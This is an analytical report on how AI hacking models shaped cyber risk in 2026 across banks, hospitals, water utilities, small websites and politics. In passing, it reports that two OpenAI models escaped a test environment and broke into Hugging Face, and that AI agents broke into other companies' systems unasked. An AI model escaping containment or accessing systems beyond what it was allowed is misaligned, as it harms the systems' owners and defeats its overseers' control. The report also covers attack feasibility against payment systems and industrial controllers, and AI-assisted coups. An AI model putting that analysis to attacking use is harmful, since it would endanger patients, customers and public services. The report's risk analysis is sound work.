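AI seems most likely to matter by making failures at different banks happen at the same time. Suppose each of five large banks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its payment systems in any week. If these failures are independent, two or more banks will fail in the same week about once in 1,900 years. Now suppose that a tenth of each bank's risk comes from a flaw in code that all five use, and that an attack through this flaw stops all of them. Each bank's risk is unchanged, but a week with two or more failures becomes about eleven times as likely. Doubling each bank's risk while keeping the failures independent would make such a week only about four times as likely.

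The claim that attackers will use a flaw in shared code against many banks at once is a judgement rather than an observation. Shared code can also help defenders, because one patch can protect every bank that installs it in time. The ESRB adds that a bank may not know about its suppliers' suppliers, and official registers of technology contracts might miss them too.

When banks share code, each may also do too little to find flaws in it. If a flaw would cost each of 50 banks $1 million in expected losses, and finding and fixing it would cost $5 million, the repair would be worth $50 million to the banks together. But no single bank would pay for it, because its own share of the benefit is only $1 million. Aldasoro and colleagues use this kind of argument to justify coordinated searches for flaws.

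If AI makes attacks easier, small banks could also become a bigger risk to the financial system. Eisenbach and colleagues examined how many banks with under $10 billion in assets an attacker would have to stop to impair one of the five most active banks. This was possible on 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, and it took an average of 24 small banks on those days. When the researchers included the American branches of foreign banks, which are often small but make large payments, it was possible on 180 days and often required only one or two institutions. Breaking into 24 banks at the same time would have taken a large, skilled team in the past, but AI could greatly reduce the people and skill needed. The attacker would still have to pick the right banks on the right day, which the researchers could do only because they had the payment records.

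Even with AI, the central bank can still lend. The Federal Reserve lent the Bank of New York $23 billion in 1985, when a software failure left the bank unable to deliver securities, and it lent heavily after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Staff can also still send payments by hand if their authorisations are up to date and the attack has not disabled the manual route.

Fedwire payments are final once they settle, so a bank that sends $1 billion to the wrong place can't cancel the transfer. It has to get the money back from whoever received it. The receiving bank can sometimes hold or return the money, but faster attacks give it less time to notice the problem.

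### The case that large banks are hard targets

The most alarming results assume that an attack stops one of the five most active banks for a whole day. Sceptics can fairly object that this is the hardest part, because these banks have some of the best defences anywhere. Eisenbach and colleagues acknowledge that such banks can spread the cost of security over a huge business, face stricter supervision and invest heavily in protecting themselves. Several also had early access to Mythos Preview. The controlled tests partly support the sceptics, because the models' clearest successes were on networks that nobody was defending.

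Supervisors also make large banks hold more liquid assets, which help with a cash shortage whatever its cause. In the real supplier attack, the very largest banks could cover missing payments from their own reserves. To cause a crisis, an attacker would have to get into a major bank or supplier and block payments long enough to do serious harm, in a way that manual payments and central bank loans couldn't offset. On current evidence, that looks unlikely in any given year.

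It is very hard to say how unlikely such an event is. *Short-Circuiting Short-Term Funding* (Khan, Paddrik and Karunamuni, 2026) takes a step towards an answer by combining transaction data from the market for short-term secured loans with ratings of each firm's cybersecurity. This at least allows for some firms being easier to break into than others. But ratings made before an AI model has examined a firm's software may not be a good guide to the flaws the model will find.

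Good defences at the largest banks also push attackers towards other targets. A supplier may be easier to break into than any of the banks it serves, and disabling it can have a similar effect to disabling several of them. A bank that is very hard to break into can still be badly prepared for a successful attack. *Cybersecurity and financial stability* (Anand, Duley and Gai, 2026) models a trade-off between protection, the chance of stopping an attack, and resilience, the ability to withstand one that succeeds.

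## Hospitals, utilities and small organisations

If a hospital's computers are down for a day, it can't make up for the delay to a patient who needed a scan that day, whereas a bank can usually correct its customers' accounts afterwards. Hospitals, water companies and small firms also tend to have less money and fewer staff for security than large banks, which makes them easier to attack.

### How a computer failure harms people

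Many attacks cause physical harm indirectly, by stopping the office computers that hold records, bookings and messages. Ransomware that locks these computers can stop a service even when its other equipment is unaffected, because staff can't work without the computers. Doctors may lose access to a patient's history and scans. A dairy with working machines may have to stop filling bottles because it can't print labels or look up orders.

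Attackers can also target operational technology. In a water plant, for example, a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) reads the water level in a tank and switches a pump on or off. Someone who can send commands to the PLC can stop the pump or keep it running too long.

Office networks are similar, so an attack that works on one company often works on another. Industrial plants vary more, and an attacker who wants to do anything more precise than shut a plant down has to know what each of its controllers does.

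### Deaths during ransomware attacks on hospitals

The most detailed evidence on deaths comes from the United States. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay linked 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They compared each attacked hospital with others in the same state during the five weeks before and after the attack. They excluded hospitals in the same local area because those would be taking in the attacked hospital's patients.

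| Outcome | Change at attacked hospitals |
|---|---|
| Emergency, inpatient and outpatient visits, first week | Down 17 to 25% |
| Emergency patients arriving by ambulance | Down 26% |
| Outpatient revenue from scans and other imaging, first week | Down 44% |
| Deaths in hospital among patients already admitted | Up 0.77 to 1.2 per 100 patients |
| The same, in the 31 most disruptive attacks | Up 1.3 to 1.9 per 100 patients |
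| Deaths within 30 days among patients already admitted | No similar rise |

Visits returned to normal within two to three weeks. The deaths are harder to interpret, because a hospital under attack may turn away its most urgent cases and treat a different mix of people. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. These patients are sicker than average, since people with long stays are more likely to be there on any given day. To allow for this, the study uses difference-in-differences, the method Mosk applied to flaw counts. It compares these patients with those who left before the attack, and makes the same comparison at hospitals that had no attack.

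The two figures for deaths in the table come from different comparison groups. Deaths rose by 0.77 per 100, or 21 percent, compared with other hospitals in the state. A result that large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time if attacks had no effect. The rise was 1.2 per 100, or 36 percent, compared with hospitals attacked later. The version published in 2026 gives 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

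An earlier version of the study estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in six years, as SecureWorld (2024) reported. That is a little under one death per attack, excluding patients not on Medicare. The study found no rise in deaths within 30 days, which also calls for caution. Some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon afterwards at home or in a hospice, or the 30-day figures may be too noisy to show a change this small.

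Nearby hospitals took in almost all the displaced emergency patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths there. But their figures combine all illnesses, so they could hide harm to the few patients for whom a delay of minutes matters. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, cites a study of people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and who were taken to hospitals near an attacked one. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent during the attack. This drop may not be typical, because the lower figure probably rests on very few people. One survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5 percent.

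The British health service saw a similar shift of patients during the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day, while activity across the whole service did not change significantly.

People's survival therefore depends heavily on having a working hospital nearby, which simultaneous attacks would make less likely. Suppose a region has five hospitals that each treat 100 patients a day, and an attack makes a hospital turn away 20. If criminals attack one hospital, the other four take five extra patients each. If they attack four, the last one has to take 80 extra. None of the studies covers a region where most hospitals were attacked at once, so adding up deaths from past attacks could badly underestimate the deaths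 from a campaign that used one flaw against many hospitals simultaneously.

The attacks in the American study happened before AI models could do much hacking, so the study can't show how many attacks to expect now. It does measure the harm from an attack, which AI may not change much. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that the hospitals criminals attacked had average operating revenue of $361 million a year, compared with $222 million for the rest. If AI makes small targets worth attacking, poorer hospitals could lose the protection that having little money gave them. McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, describes rural hospitals that already struggle with few patients and rising costs. Their patients may also face a long drive to the next emergency room.

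### Attacks on water systems in 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, hackers attacked operational technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, they shut down the controls for the well and the treatment plant. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, report that the city could temporarily supply only the water in its tower. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. The tower usually holds enough for two days, so nobody lost water.

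Plymouth, a much larger city, had communication problems at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, and crews ran the system by hand. Maple Plain declared a local emergency but kept its water running, The Hacker News reported. American intelligence agencies think Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), though the government has not formally accused anyone.

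In December, the industrial security firm Dragos revealed that a second wave of attacks had taken place in July. NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) reports that the two waves together hit thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries, at oil, gas and manufacturing companies as well as water utilities. In the second wave, the hackers tried to disable alarms and push equipment towards its limits. Such changes are harder to notice than a locked screen, because an operator has to remember the old setting to see that it has changed. NPR does not mention any accidents resulting from the attacks.

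The malware in the second wave, which Dragos calls TURNTAG, sent commands directly to devices that anyone could reach over the internet, so the hackers did not need a new flaw or a stolen password. Ryan Pearson of Dragos told NPR that disrupting equipment on a large scale "now depends on exposure, not skill". A model that finds flaws adds little to an attack like this, and a patch may not prevent it, because the device is doing what it was designed to do.

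It is unclear how much AI helped. Stengle and Tucker's account of the Minnesota attacks doesn't mention AI. Monitum OT's *Dragos says Iran-linked water utility malware was simple and likely AI-written* (2026), a short summary of another outlet's story, apparently refers to TURNTAG. If the summary is accurate, AI probably helped write simple malware that a moderately skilled programmer could have written without it.

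The evidence is much better for an earlier attack on the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown intruder entered its office network in January 2026, during a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files from the intrusions, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The intruder used Claude for most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line program, and used OpenAI's models to analyse the stolen data. The methods were well known, but AI reduced days or weeks of programming to hours.

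The intruder had shown no interest in industrial equipment. While surveying the office network, Claude found a server that passed data between the offices and the plant, and identified it as a valuable target. It then researched the product and tried a long list of likely passwords, but an ordinary password screen kept it out. Dragos found no sign that the intruder got into the plant's controls. Even so, AI gave someone with no apparent knowledge of water plants a plausible route towards one. The intruder used commercial models released before Mythos Preview, and a stronger model might have found another way in.

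Attackers were making similar preparations in the United States by the summer. On 19 August, the NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens PLCs in factories, power and water systems, and food production. The attackers were surveying the devices and developing tools, the agencies said, which could lead to equipment damage and safety incidents.

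### Why causing damage is harder than stopping a plant

The same location in a controller's memory might set the speed of a pump in one plant and hold the temperature of a tank in another. An attacker who changes the value without knowing what it represents may achieve nothing or trigger an automatic shutdown. To cause a particular kind of damage, the attacker needs to know how the process works, what each controller does and which readings will alert the staff.

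Malware called ZionSiphon was meant to raise chlorine levels in Israeli plants that turn seawater into drinking water, and its author apparently used AI to write it. According to Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, the malware looks for programs and files that do not exist, probably because the AI-written code used guessed names. Dragos thinks a working version would take months of research on the particular plant, and probably a break-in to collect information. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* also found no industrial control code in the malware that could make the intended changes. Dragos sells security for industrial networks, so playing down a threat goes against its commercial interest, which makes its judgement more believable.

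*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), an August survey of 226 sources on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, reached a similar conclusion. It found that AI can make it easier to move from office systems to industrial ones, but that attackers still need to understand the industrial process and the site. The evidence was strongest for AI that assists a human attacker, and weak for AI that compromises infrastructure by itself. But the literature search ended in January 2026, so it missed Mythos Preview and everything after it. A later version of Mythos Preview has since completed AISI's simulated industrial network in some of its attempts.

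Attackers' need for site knowledge may also protect plants less than it used to. Much of that knowledge is in manuals, drawings and maintenance records on office computers. A model that has broken into the office network could read thousands of pages in a night and work out which controller runs which pump. It would still miss anything the operators know but haven't written down, such as a valve that has stuck since last winter.

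Mechanical safety devices may stop even an attacker who understands the plant. A spring holds a pressure relief valve shut until the pressure inside is high enough to push it open, and no command over a network can change the spring. The size of the equipment also limits what an attacker can do. For example, a chlorine pump may be able to deliver at most twice the normal dose, whatever its settings.

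Some safety systems are computers, though, and attackers have targeted them. According to Dragos, TRISIS was the first malware to target safety systems that shut a plant down when readings become dangerous. Safety devices also do little to prevent outages, because they usually protect people by stopping the process. An attack using malware that Dragos discovered in 2024 cut off heating to hundreds of apartment buildings in Ukraine.

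Power grids fit the same pattern. Dragos wrote in 2021 that the attackers who had seriously disrupted electricity supplies used specialised malware and deep knowledge of their targets. Its latest annual report, as summarised by daily.dev, describes a Russia-linked attack on small, scattered energy sites in Poland as the first major coordinated attack on such sites. If many of these sites use the same controllers, they may be more attractive to attackers than a single large power station, because what attackers learn about one site would apply to the others.

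### Equipment that nobody can patch

A bank can move its customers to a second data centre while it updates the first, but a small water plant may have only one set of controls and have to stop treating water to patch them. Braham's tower would give staff two days to do this, but a hospital can't turn off its intensive care monitors for even an hour unless it has spares. NPR reports that the problem is hard to solve partly because shutting down critical systems for updates is dangerous and nobody can properly secure some ageing equipment. Thapa and colleagues add that operators get few chances to test changes and often depend on suppliers whose products they can't inspect.

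Some flaws will never be patched. Pumps and scanners can outlast the firms that made their software, and then nobody may have the original code or the right to change it. In the two-race model, the installation rate *p* is zero for such a machine, so if attackers try at all, their chance of winning after the flaw becomes public, b/(b + p), is 100 percent. When a well-meaning researcher finds and publishes a flaw in one of these machines, it helps the owner only if it persuades them to replace the machine or disconnect it.

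Encryption also becomes less secure with age. RSA, a method for encrypting data and signing software, is secure only if a very large number is hard to split into its prime factors. Some old devices still use 1024-bit numbers, which have about 309 digits, while newer systems use longer ones. The US standards agency, NIST, disallowed 1024-bit keys for new digital signatures after 2013. AI could make the remaining 1024-bit keys less safe if it found a way to factor them with less computing power or a way around older protections on signatures.

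Either discovery could matter a great deal for a device that uses a short key to check that an update comes from its maker, because someone who could forge the maker's signature could install their own software. If the key is built into a chip, the maker can't send out a longer one, and the owner may have to replace the device.

Few utilities have the staff to keep track of all this. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, and many serve places like Braham. Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, counts rural water utilities among the country's most vulnerable operators. According to the daily.dev summary, fewer than 10 percent of industrial networks have any security monitoring. The controlled tests, in which nobody was defending the network, are therefore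 a better guide to these utilities than to a large bank.

JPMorganChase had access to Mythos Preview from the start. The water and healthcare organisations that joined Project Glasswing later were mostly ones whose failure could affect huge numbers of people. A town of 1,700 is more likely to benefit indirectly, if the maker of its controllers uses a strong model to find flaws and the town can install the fix.

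An advantage of old equipment is that people can often run it by hand. Plymouth's crews kept its water system going without the automatic controls. This might be harder at a newer plant with fewer staff, so replacing all the old equipment would not remove the risk.

### Households, small firms and volunteer-run websites

LessWrong is an online forum, run by a small team, where people discuss AI and reasoning. On 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one of its administrators posted *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*. The administrator wrote that the team often chooses speed over security and had no immediate plans to change this, and that users should not keep highly sensitive information in private messages or drafts. A code audit was still too expensive to be worthwhile, but the administrator thought a lower price might change that.

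The administrator did not think criminals would be very interested in LessWrong, because the forum doesn't store credit card details and keeps passwords only in scrambled form. If someone stole its database, the most likely result would be an automated search for anything that looked like a password, a cryptocurrency key or a key for using AI models. This seems a reasonable guess, and it applies to many small sites, where the data worth stealing is what a few users once pasted into a message and forgot.

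Deleting old data would reduce the damage, but the administrator said that deleting it reliably, including from backups, would take many months of engineering. One commenter suggested emailing users their old messages and then deleting those messages from the site, arguing that large email providers were much better defended and had early access to models like Mythos Preview. A small site's users may well be safer if the site stores less of their data and leaves the rest to a company with a security team.

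The two-race model gives a rough estimate of how much automatic updates help households. Suppose attackers take a month on average to build an exploit after a patch comes out. Someone who takes two months on average to install the patch has a 67 percent chance of still being unpatched when the exploit is ready. If the device updates itself in a day on average, the chance falls to about 3 percent. Updates can't protect anyone from a zero-day, but they shorten the time attackers can use it once the maker finds out and releases a patch.

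When the maker of a home router ends support, the updates stop. The router may then be the weakest device in the house, because people rarely think about it until it stops working. Updates also stop for a niche plug-in, a small add-on for a browser or website, when its author loses interest. A village club's website may update its main software every night and still run a booking plug-in that nobody has maintained since 2019.

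Updates can also carry attacks. If criminals take over a plug-in author's account, automatic updating will deliver their code to every user. The LessWrong administrator advises software developers to wait a few days before installing new versions of the components they use, so that someone else can discover a bad one. This conflicts with the advice to patch at once. How long to wait depends on whether a tampered update or a known flaw is more dangerous, and for a browser from a large company, the known flaw almost certainly is.

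A family that keeps its devices updated can still have its data stolen when a shop or clinic is hacked, or install malware because a message looked convincing. Small firms face the same risks with more at stake, since they hold customers' data and may be able to pay a larger ransom. Many have no security staff, which makes their networks similar to the small, weakly defended ones that AISI judged Mythos Preview able to attack by itself.

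Attackers who use ransomware against households usually demand hundreds or thousands of dollars. The LessWrong administrator, who is a software engineer and not a security specialist, observed that these attackers had so far left online backup accounts alone, and suspected that attacking them was not worth the programming effort. If so, AI could remove that protection by reducing the effort. A family with photographs on a laptop and in an online backup could then lose both copies in one attack, because the consumer services the administrator knew of let anyone with the account's password delete the backup immediately.

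## Why political and physical effects arrive at different times

Hackers shut down Braham's well nearly sixteen weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and there is little evidence that AI helped them. American officials had reacted within days of the announcement. That week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and the heads of some of the largest US banks to discuss the weaknesses the model had revealed, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*.

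The table compares the main events of 2026. A capability didn't necessarily cause the physical effect in the same row, since many of the attackers didn't need a new flaw and may not have used the newest models.

| 2026 | Capability | Political effect | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Bessent and Powell meet bank chiefs; the model dominates a global finance meeting | No known harm from the model |
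| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview completes both of AISI's simulated networks | British authorities issue guidance to financial firms | Attackers take over more than 700 Ghost sites |
| June | Anthropic introduces Mythos 5 | The US government bars foreigners from Mythos 5, then relents; the Five Eyes agencies issue a warning | All customers temporarily lose Mythos 5 |
| July | Kimi K3 completes an AISI network once in ten attempts | Two House members propose an AI "kill switch" | OpenAI's models break into another company during a test; hackers stop a Minnesota water plant |
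| August and September | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking | The Financial Stability Board warns the G20; a House bill offers utilities AI tools | Thieves steal from small Indian lenders |
| October | Project Glasswing's members are due to get newer models | India's cybersecurity agency warns financial firms | Thieves take $6.3 billion from Binance |
| November and early December | GPT-6.2 Astra gets through AISI's newest network on every attempt | Bills, a senators' letter and a House hearing | Outages hit Microsoft, American banks and the NSA |

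### Meetings in days, laws in years

The week after Bessent's meeting, finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Most had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but they talked mostly about Mythos Preview. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said no framework existed for governing such models. Most European regulators had not been able to test the model, so they were reacting to Anthropic's description of it and to the harm they thought it might do.

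This is reasonable, because a meeting does little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, while a mistaken binding rule does more. Bailey said that rules made too early might miss their target or distort the technology's development, and that things could "get out of control" if they came too late.

Formal warnings took longer than remarks to reporters. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system. In April, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) highlighted three areas to watch: government bonds, asset valuations and private credit. By the end of August, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) had called AI's potential effect on cyber risk "the most immediate concern to the financial system".

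Other authorities had issued warnings in the meantime. In May, the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority told financial firms to improve their defences against AI-related attacks (Muncaster, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). On 22 June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to patch faster and to start using AI for defence before attackers used it against them (PYMNTS, *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around*, 2026).

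Governments can also impose binding rules quickly if existing law lets them. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The government let certain trusted partners back in on 26 June and lifted the controls, subject to negotiated conditions, on 30 June, less than a month after imposing them (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*).

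New laws are much slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The wait continues after a bill passes. A September bill on AI agents would give NIST, the US standards agency, a year after enactment to write the required standards, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). A June bill from Senator Mark Warner would allow nine months to update the cybersecurity plans for critical industries. His office (2026) says some of these plans are more than a decade old.

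At a House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison asked how effective a rule could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed completely by then (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that pace continues, the length will grow about 34-fold in two years and 200-fold in three, and a rule based on what models could do at the start would be badly out of date. But a duty to report serious incidents or to let outside experts test a model doesn't depend on a particular level of ability, so Burlison's objection applies less to such rules.

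Burlison would prefer to see first where existing laws fall short. One gap is already visible in the main American law against hacking, which requires someone to have intended the unauthorised access. In many of the recent cases where AI agents broke into other companies' systems, nobody had asked them to. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, told the same hearing that people had still designed and supervised the tests, and that the law can require them to take reasonable care in doing so.

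Officials mostly issued warnings because of what a model might do, but lawmakers tended to propose bills after something had gone wrong. Representative Josh Gottheimer's AI Cyber Defense Act followed the attacks on water systems, according to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026). The bill would authorise $100 million from 2027 to 2031 to give operators of critical infrastructure free access to advanced models, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. On 17 November, five days after the first of that month's outages, two House members introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to investigate cyber and AI incidents. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers this bill and several other proposals. Warner's June bill fits this pattern less well, as does a separate board that Senator Ed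 Markey proposed in September, two months before the outages.

Lawmakers can respond to an event in five days and still take years to change what a company has to do. The ROOT CAUSE Act and Markey's bill both went to committee. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by 3 January must start again (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*).

### Why attacks take longer

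An attacker has more to do than an official who calls a meeting. To steal from a bank with a new model, a criminal group has to get the model, choose a target and find a way to turn access into money. These steps have to happen in order, so very early harm is unlikely.

Suppose each of the three steps takes two months on average, with a constant chance of finishing at any moment. One group then has about a 1.4 percent chance of completing all three within a month and a 19 percent chance within three months. If 20 groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 25 percent after one month and about 99 percent after three. If they can all download the model on the first day, the first step disappears, and the chance that at least one succeeds within a month rises from 25 to 85 percent. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that physical harm may depend more on when a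 capable open-weight model appears than on the original announcement, which officials react to.

By November, attackers clearly had some automation. That month, the FBI warned about a Chinese tool that can carry out much of a break-in by itself and that attackers had used dozens of times in Japan, South Korea and the United States (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

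Repairs can cause disruption sooner because a bank already has access to its own computers and can start changing them as soon as it has a list of flaws. Executives attributed the November bank outages to such repairs, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on television that some systems taken down for patching were "not coming back as expected".

Fear of an attack could stop a service even without a patch. PYMNTS reports that Japan's banking industry was considering pre-emptive shutdowns in June. If a bank did this, customers would lose access to their money because of an attack that might never happen.

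One of the July break-ins involved no criminal. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI was already running the models, so nobody had to obtain them, and nobody chose the target to make money. An accident like this can happen before a model's public release, so the usual delay between capability and harm doesn't apply. The break-in also had a quick political effect. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office, dates the bill to 23 July, only days after the disclosure. *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the FSB's August letter also cited the break-in, so by then the Board was responding to an actual event as well as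 to expected harm.

### Coups and smaller groups

A more serious political worry is that whoever controls a very capable hacking model could gain power over others, within a country or between countries.

A coup normally needs many people. The plotters have to cut off loyal commanders, control what the public hears and keep other troops from intervening, and anyone they ask for help might warn the government. If a plot needs 50 people and each has a 3 percent chance of giving it away, it stays secret 22 percent of the time. If an AI model replaces most of them and the plot needs only five people, it stays secret 86 percent of the time. Even a few hours without phones or payments might delay resistance until the new rulers appeared to be in control. If armies come to depend on autonomous weapons, plotters might also be able to disable or take over some of them.

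For such a coup to work, the plotters would need a model well ahead of the defenders' models, or would have to act before the defenders patched their systems. They would also have to break into several well-guarded systems at about the same time. The hardest condition to meet may be replacing the people who could stop the coup. A model might replace a team of hackers, but the plotters would still need soldiers and officials to obey them, at least until machines do much of that work too. A hacking model would therefore probably shrink the technical team much more than the total number of people the plotters need.

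### Threats between states

A government with such a model might also threaten to shut down another country's banks or power unless that country changed a policy. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that threats like this rarely work. People can usually repair the damage from a cyberattack fairly quickly, so it doesn't weaken a country for long. The threat is also hard to make believable, because the target may assume it is a bluff unless the attacker gives proof, and the proof would show the target what to fix. Gartzke calls cyber capabilities with this problem "use and lose" capabilities.

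Coercion is even harder when the attacker stays anonymous, because a government can't give in to a demand if it doesn't know who is making it. Gartzke compares a cyberattack to an imaginary Pearl Harbor in which Japanese bombs only disabled American ships for hours, days or weeks. Japan would have started a war with the United States and gained almost nothing, unless it could follow the raid with an invasion. Gartzke concludes that cyberattacks mostly help countries with strong armies, because they can take advantage of the temporary disruption.

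This argument was written long before AI models could find flaws, and part of it depends on exploits being scarce. Proving that an exploit works lets the target patch the flaw, but an attacker with 20 exploits can reveal one and still have 19. If a model finds new ones every week, the threat comes from the model, which the target can't patch. Gartzke contrasts cyberattacks with stealth aircraft, which remained useful to the United States after its enemies learned about them. A good enough hacking model might also remain useful after its targets learn about it. Repeated attacks could also make temporary damage last, for example by taking down a payment system for two days in every ten.

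But the attacker would have to keep finding flaws that the target's own models had missed. The target would also have to decide that giving in was better than enduring the attacks or retaliating, and countries have often endured much worse than a failed payment system. So Gartzke's argument still seems stronger for countries with good defences and their own access to advanced models than for a small country with neither.

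The argument about coups is easier to reconcile with Gartzke's because it combines temporary disruption with physical force. Cheaper hacking could matter a great deal to plotters, but only if they already have troops in the capital who can take advantage of a few hours of confusion.

The attacks of 2026 provide little evidence of successful coercion. American agencies suspect Iran of the Minnesota attacks, but published accounts show no sign that the United States made a concession because of them. Theft differs from coercion because the victim doesn't have to agree to anything. If the FBI is right about Binance, North Korea gained money it can spend on other things, and that benefit lasts longer than an outage. Gartzke accepts that spying and some kinds of political theft work best when nobody knows who is responsible.

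### Power over who gets the model

A company or government can also gain power by deciding who may use a model for defence, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. At the end of May, Bailey said that British banks had still not arranged access to Mythos Preview. A country in that position depends on a foreign company and on the government that can give that company orders.

The June order showed how suddenly such access can end. A government can threaten to withdraw a model without breaking into anything. The threat reveals no flaw, so the government can repeat it without facing Gartzke's "use and lose" problem. But the order is only weak evidence of coercion between states. The US government cited national security, access returned within weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The negotiated conditions were for lifting controls on Anthropic's products, so the clearest shift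 in power was between Washington and the company.

Whether a threat to cut off another country's access to the best closed models would work depends on what other models that country could use. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a country that lost access would fall back by about that much. This might be tolerable in a quiet year but very dangerous during a conflict. A gap of several years would give whoever controlled the best model much more power over everyone else. That power would mostly disappear if open-weight models caught up, but criminals would then also have models as capable as the best closed ones.

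### When an event is both

A bank outage has a physical effect when a customer can't pay for groceries, and a political one when Congress asks why it happened. Both effects occurred in the same week in November. By 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds had written to Clayton asking for a national programme of AI-based defences, and two days later 26 House members announced a caucus on AI safety. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers it notable that seven of them were Republicans, because the White House opposes regulating AI.

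Political action can also cause physical effects. The June order made working software unavailable to Anthropic's customers. Official pressure to patch faster might have contributed to some of November's outages, though nobody has shown that any particular warning led to a faulty patch.

Early action can also delay harm, which makes the two timelines hard to interpret. The April meetings may have led banks to fix flaws that criminals would otherwise have used over the summer, or criminals may not have been ready and the meetings made no difference. An outsider would see the same quiet summer either way, so the delay between the first warnings and the first large losses doesn't prove that the warnings were exaggerated. Separating political from physical effects still helps to date events, as long as nobody treats the two as independent.

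### Signs that either timeline is getting shorter

The clearest evidence of faster physical effects would be records of a model discovering an unknown flaw that thieves then used against a bank. The reported thefts have so far lacked such records. Thefts of this kind soon after the release of each new open-weight model would be especially worrying. A smaller gap between closed and open models would give an earlier warning, because it would shorten the attackers' first step. Another very large theft by fake job interview would be much weaker evidence of faster effects.

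A shorter time from an incident to a rule that companies must follow would be better evidence that the political timeline was shrinking than more official warnings, since officials were already reacting within days in April. If Congress passed the ROOT CAUSE Act before 3 January, it would have taken less than seven weeks, which would be remarkably fast. A permanent investigation board or a new emergency power could also speed up responses to later incidents. The "kill switch" bill, for example, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against dangerous AI systems without waiting for another law.

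Showing a change in who holds power would require different evidence, such as a government abandoning a policy because another country threatened to cut off its access to a model, or an exposed coup plot that relied on a model to disable communications. The table includes no events of either kind.

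## What defenders can do and how well it works

Defenders have chances to stop an attack from before anyone outside knows about the flaw until after an intruder has locked the files. Most of the available defences are older than the AI models. The models have made some of these defences much cheaper and left defenders less time to use the others.

### Searching one's own code

A bank can run a strong model over its own programs, including ones no outsider has seen. The model reads the code, reports suspected flaws and, if the bank allows it, builds an exploit to prove each one is real. The best time to do this is before a program goes into use.

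Using AI to search for flaws is cheap, but checking the results is expensive because it takes specialists' time. If a model reports 1,000 suspected flaws and a specialist needs four hours to check each one, the checking takes 4,000 hours, or more than two years of work for one person, before anyone fixes a flaw.

Software makers with early access to Mythos Preview clearly found more flaws, but banks don't publish comparable figures for their private code. Aldasoro and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that develop AI as well as use it withstand cyber risk best. Large banks are much better placed to develop AI than small ones.

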